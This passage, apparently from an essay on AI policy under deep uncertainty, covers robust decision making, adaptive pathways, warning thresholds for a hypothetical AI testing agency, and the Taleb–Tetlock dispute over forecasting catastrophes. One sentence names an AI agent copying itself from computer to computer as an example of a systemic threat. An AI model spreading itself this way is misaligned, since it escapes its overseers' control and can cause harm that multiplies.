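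False alarms are another reason for caution. *False Dichotomy Alert* (Tetlock, Lu and Mellers, 2022) gives hypothetical error rates based on forecasting tournaments. To catch 84% of real dangers, skilled forecasters would also raise alarms in 50% of safe cases, and ordinary forecasters in 67%. If 10 in every 100 cases are dangerous, the skilled forecasters would raise about 53 alarms, only eight of them real, so an automatic pause after every alarm would be unnecessary about five times out of six.

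The sensible compromise is to automate responses that take few resources and leave more demanding ones to judgement. An alarm could always lead to extra tests by outsiders within two weeks, and decision-makers could then use the results to judge whether a pause is necessary. Someone outside the company should have the power to change the trigger.

### Robust decision making

The agency's choice had only two plans and two futures. Robert Lempert and his colleagues at RAND developed robust decision making for problems with many more of both, where people can't agree on the probabilities. It has five steps:

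1. The people involved list their goals, the possible plans and the main uncertainties, and analysts build a model that connects them.
2. The analysts run each plan through hundreds or thousands of combinations of assumptions.
3. They look for what the plan's failures have in common.
4. They compare the plans and work out how likely the bad futures would have to be before a different plan was better.
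5. They change the plans to reduce the failures, usually by adding signs to watch for and actions to take if those signs appear, then test the new versions.

In an early study of climate policy, researchers tested carbon taxes and technology subsidies in 1,611 simulated futures. Combining the two was a robust choice whether the researchers sought low regret in as many futures as possible or the smallest maximum regret.

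The testing agency could start with 12 futures, which combine three rates of AI progress, two budgets and two levels of access to companies' models. Suppose the testing centre fails in the four futures where progress doubles and succeeds in the rest. The agency would then know that the pace of progress matters more than its budget or access. It could still build the centre, and also sign a contract with outside testers that takes effect if the index rises by more than 10 points in six months.

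The fourth step is why this method can help people who disagree. In the agency's original choice, officials who put the chance of a shock at 5%, 20% and 35% could all support the trend-based plan, because all three estimates are below 43%. They would need to settle their disagreement only if some estimates were above 43% and others below it. Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, goes further, arguing that using several models and involving the public could repair broken conversations between experts, officials and citizens.

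*Tactical and operational exploratory modeling for AI* proposes software that many AI policy groups could use to test plans in thousands of scenarios. But a plan that succeeds in 90% of simulated futures doesn't have a 90% chance of success, because the analysts decided how many futures of each kind to include. Running more simulations also won't reveal a kind of failure that nobody has thought of.

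### Adaptive pathways

Marjolijn Haasnoot and her colleagues developed adaptive pathways for Dutch water management, where a planner may have to make decisions about a dyke long before knowing how far the sea will rise. The planner first works out the conditions under which the present defences would stop working. For example, a dyke might be good enough for one metre of sea-level rise, whenever that happens. The planner then uses climate scenarios to estimate a range of dates when those conditions could be reached.

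Next, the planner lists what could replace or strengthen the dyke, how much sea-level rise each option could handle, and which options would rule out others later. The planner then maps these as routes, marking where it is possible to switch from one to another. The plan consists of what to build now, what to do to keep later options open (such as reserving land) and a signal for starting the next step. The signal has to come early enough to leave time for construction.

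For the testing agency, the signal for starting the security work is

signal = level at which the present arrangements fail − (growth per year × years needed to prepare)

With a limit of 190 and six months of preparation, the agency should start when the record reaches 183 if the index is rising by 14 points a year, or 176 if it is rising by 28. In November 2026 the record was 174, two points below the lower threshold. Starting too late risks repeating what happened with METR's tests, which the best models outgrew before longer tasks were available.

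A good signal changes steadily and gives few false alarms. Floods are a poor signal for rebuilding a dyke because they are rare, so several years without one are weak evidence about sea level. For the same reason, an agency shouldn't wait for a catastrophic AI incident before hiring investigators.

Being able to change course can be worth more than either fixed plan. Suppose an adaptive plan is worth 9 if the trend holds, because monitoring takes resources, and 5 after a shock. On average, it beats the trend-based plan if the chance of a shock is above 25%, and the robust plan if the chance is below 67%. Its largest regret is 1. These numbers assume the warning comes in time. After a sudden shock, the adaptive plan might be worth little more than the trend-based plan.

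### Does preparation need probabilities?

Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020), in *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables*, argue for preparation over prediction when a few enormous events cause most of the harm. They cite the Dutch, who build their dykes for extreme sea levels, including ones higher than any on record. Waiting for better evidence is dangerous in such cases, because the evidence often arrives with the disaster. Uncertainty is itself a reason to act, just as a passenger who doubts the pilot's skill should get off before take-off.

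In a later paper, Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023), in *The Probability Conflation*, explain mathematically why the probability of a disaster isn't enough. If P(x) is the chance of damage greater than x, the expected loss from cases above a threshold K is

K × P(K) + ∫ P(x) dx, with the integral running from K to infinity

The first part counts every such disaster as if it caused exactly K in damage. The second adds the damage beyond K. For a power law with tail exponent α, the total is K × P(K) × α ÷ (α − 1). Suppose two threats each have a 1% chance of causing over $1 billion in damage. Multiplying the probability by the threshold gives $10 million for each. But the expected loss is $15 million if α is 3, and $110 million if α is 1.1. Even an exactly correct forecast of 1% therefore doesn't show which threat is worse.

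Taleb and colleagues therefore doubt that better probabilities help decision-makers. They ask whether raising the estimated chance of a conflict in the South China Sea from 15% to 17% would make any practical difference.

Tetlock and colleagues, replying to the earlier paper, agree that society should prepare much more for catastrophes. But serious preparation soon becomes very expensive, so governments must choose between threats. That requires at least an implicit view of which threats are more likely. Without one, anyone with a frightening enough story could block a technology, such as genetically modified crops or the Large Hadron Collider. Their example is a president who, in the autumn of 2019, raises the estimated chance of a pandemic in 2020 from 1% to 10%.

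Whether such a change in probability matters depends on how much it costs to prepare, because a better probability is valuable only if it could change the decision. If a measure costs $1 million and would prevent a loss of $20 million, it is worth buying when the chance of the loss is above 5%. Going from 1% to 10% would therefore change the decision, while going from 15% to 17% would not.

Each side also has a weak point. Taleb and colleagues limit their case for precaution to systemic risks that multiply, as an infection does. That would include an AI agent that copied itself from computer to computer, but not a chatbot that gave one customer bad advice. This limit doesn't settle how improbable a systemic threat has to be before a government can ignore it. Tetlock and colleagues concede that forecasting skill may fall towards zero as events get rarer, and that the tournaments used questions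 about events with a probability between about 10% and 90%.

For AI, this suggests using probabilities only to rank threats roughly, by factors of ten, and putting more effort into estimating how much damage each could do. If the loss in the example could be either $20 million or $2 billion, the minimum probability that justifies acting would be either 5% or 0.05%. Learning which loss is right would matter far more than slightly improving the probability estimate.

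### Keeping preparation within limits

The usual argument for preparing is that preparing too little does more harm than preparing too much. Sarma and colleagues warn that this argument can justify almost any level of spending, since someone can always defend one more measure by pointing to a catastrophe. Fifty measures that each cost 2% of a budget use all of it. Some harms are also hard to see. Strict rules can favour large companies that can afford lawyers, and nobody can count the research that never happened.

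An organisation can save money by paying for abilities that help in several emergencies. Suppose a response team costs 5 and would prevent a loss of 50 from any of four threats, each with a 3% chance of occurring. Against any one threat, the team is worth only 1.5 on average, so an organisation that assessed each threat separately would reject it every time. Against all four, it is worth 6, more than it costs. A fixed yearly limit on such spending also helps, because a new proposal has to be better than something already funded.

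Plans based on trends have the opposite problem, because they can look varied but depend on a single assumption. An agency might use the same growth rate to set its security date, hiring, computer purchases, legal threshold and training budget. If each plan has a 20% chance of failing and the failures are independent, the chance that all five fail is about 0.03%. If the plans fail only when the growth rate is wrong, they all fail together, and the chance is 20%.

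Adding a sixth plan based on the same growth rate would do nothing about this. The agency should write down the assumption behind each plan, count how many plans depend on it, and keep at least one plan that would still work if that assumption were wrong. It should check its emergency plans in the same way, because several agencies may be relying on the same few outside experts, who can't help all of them in the same week.
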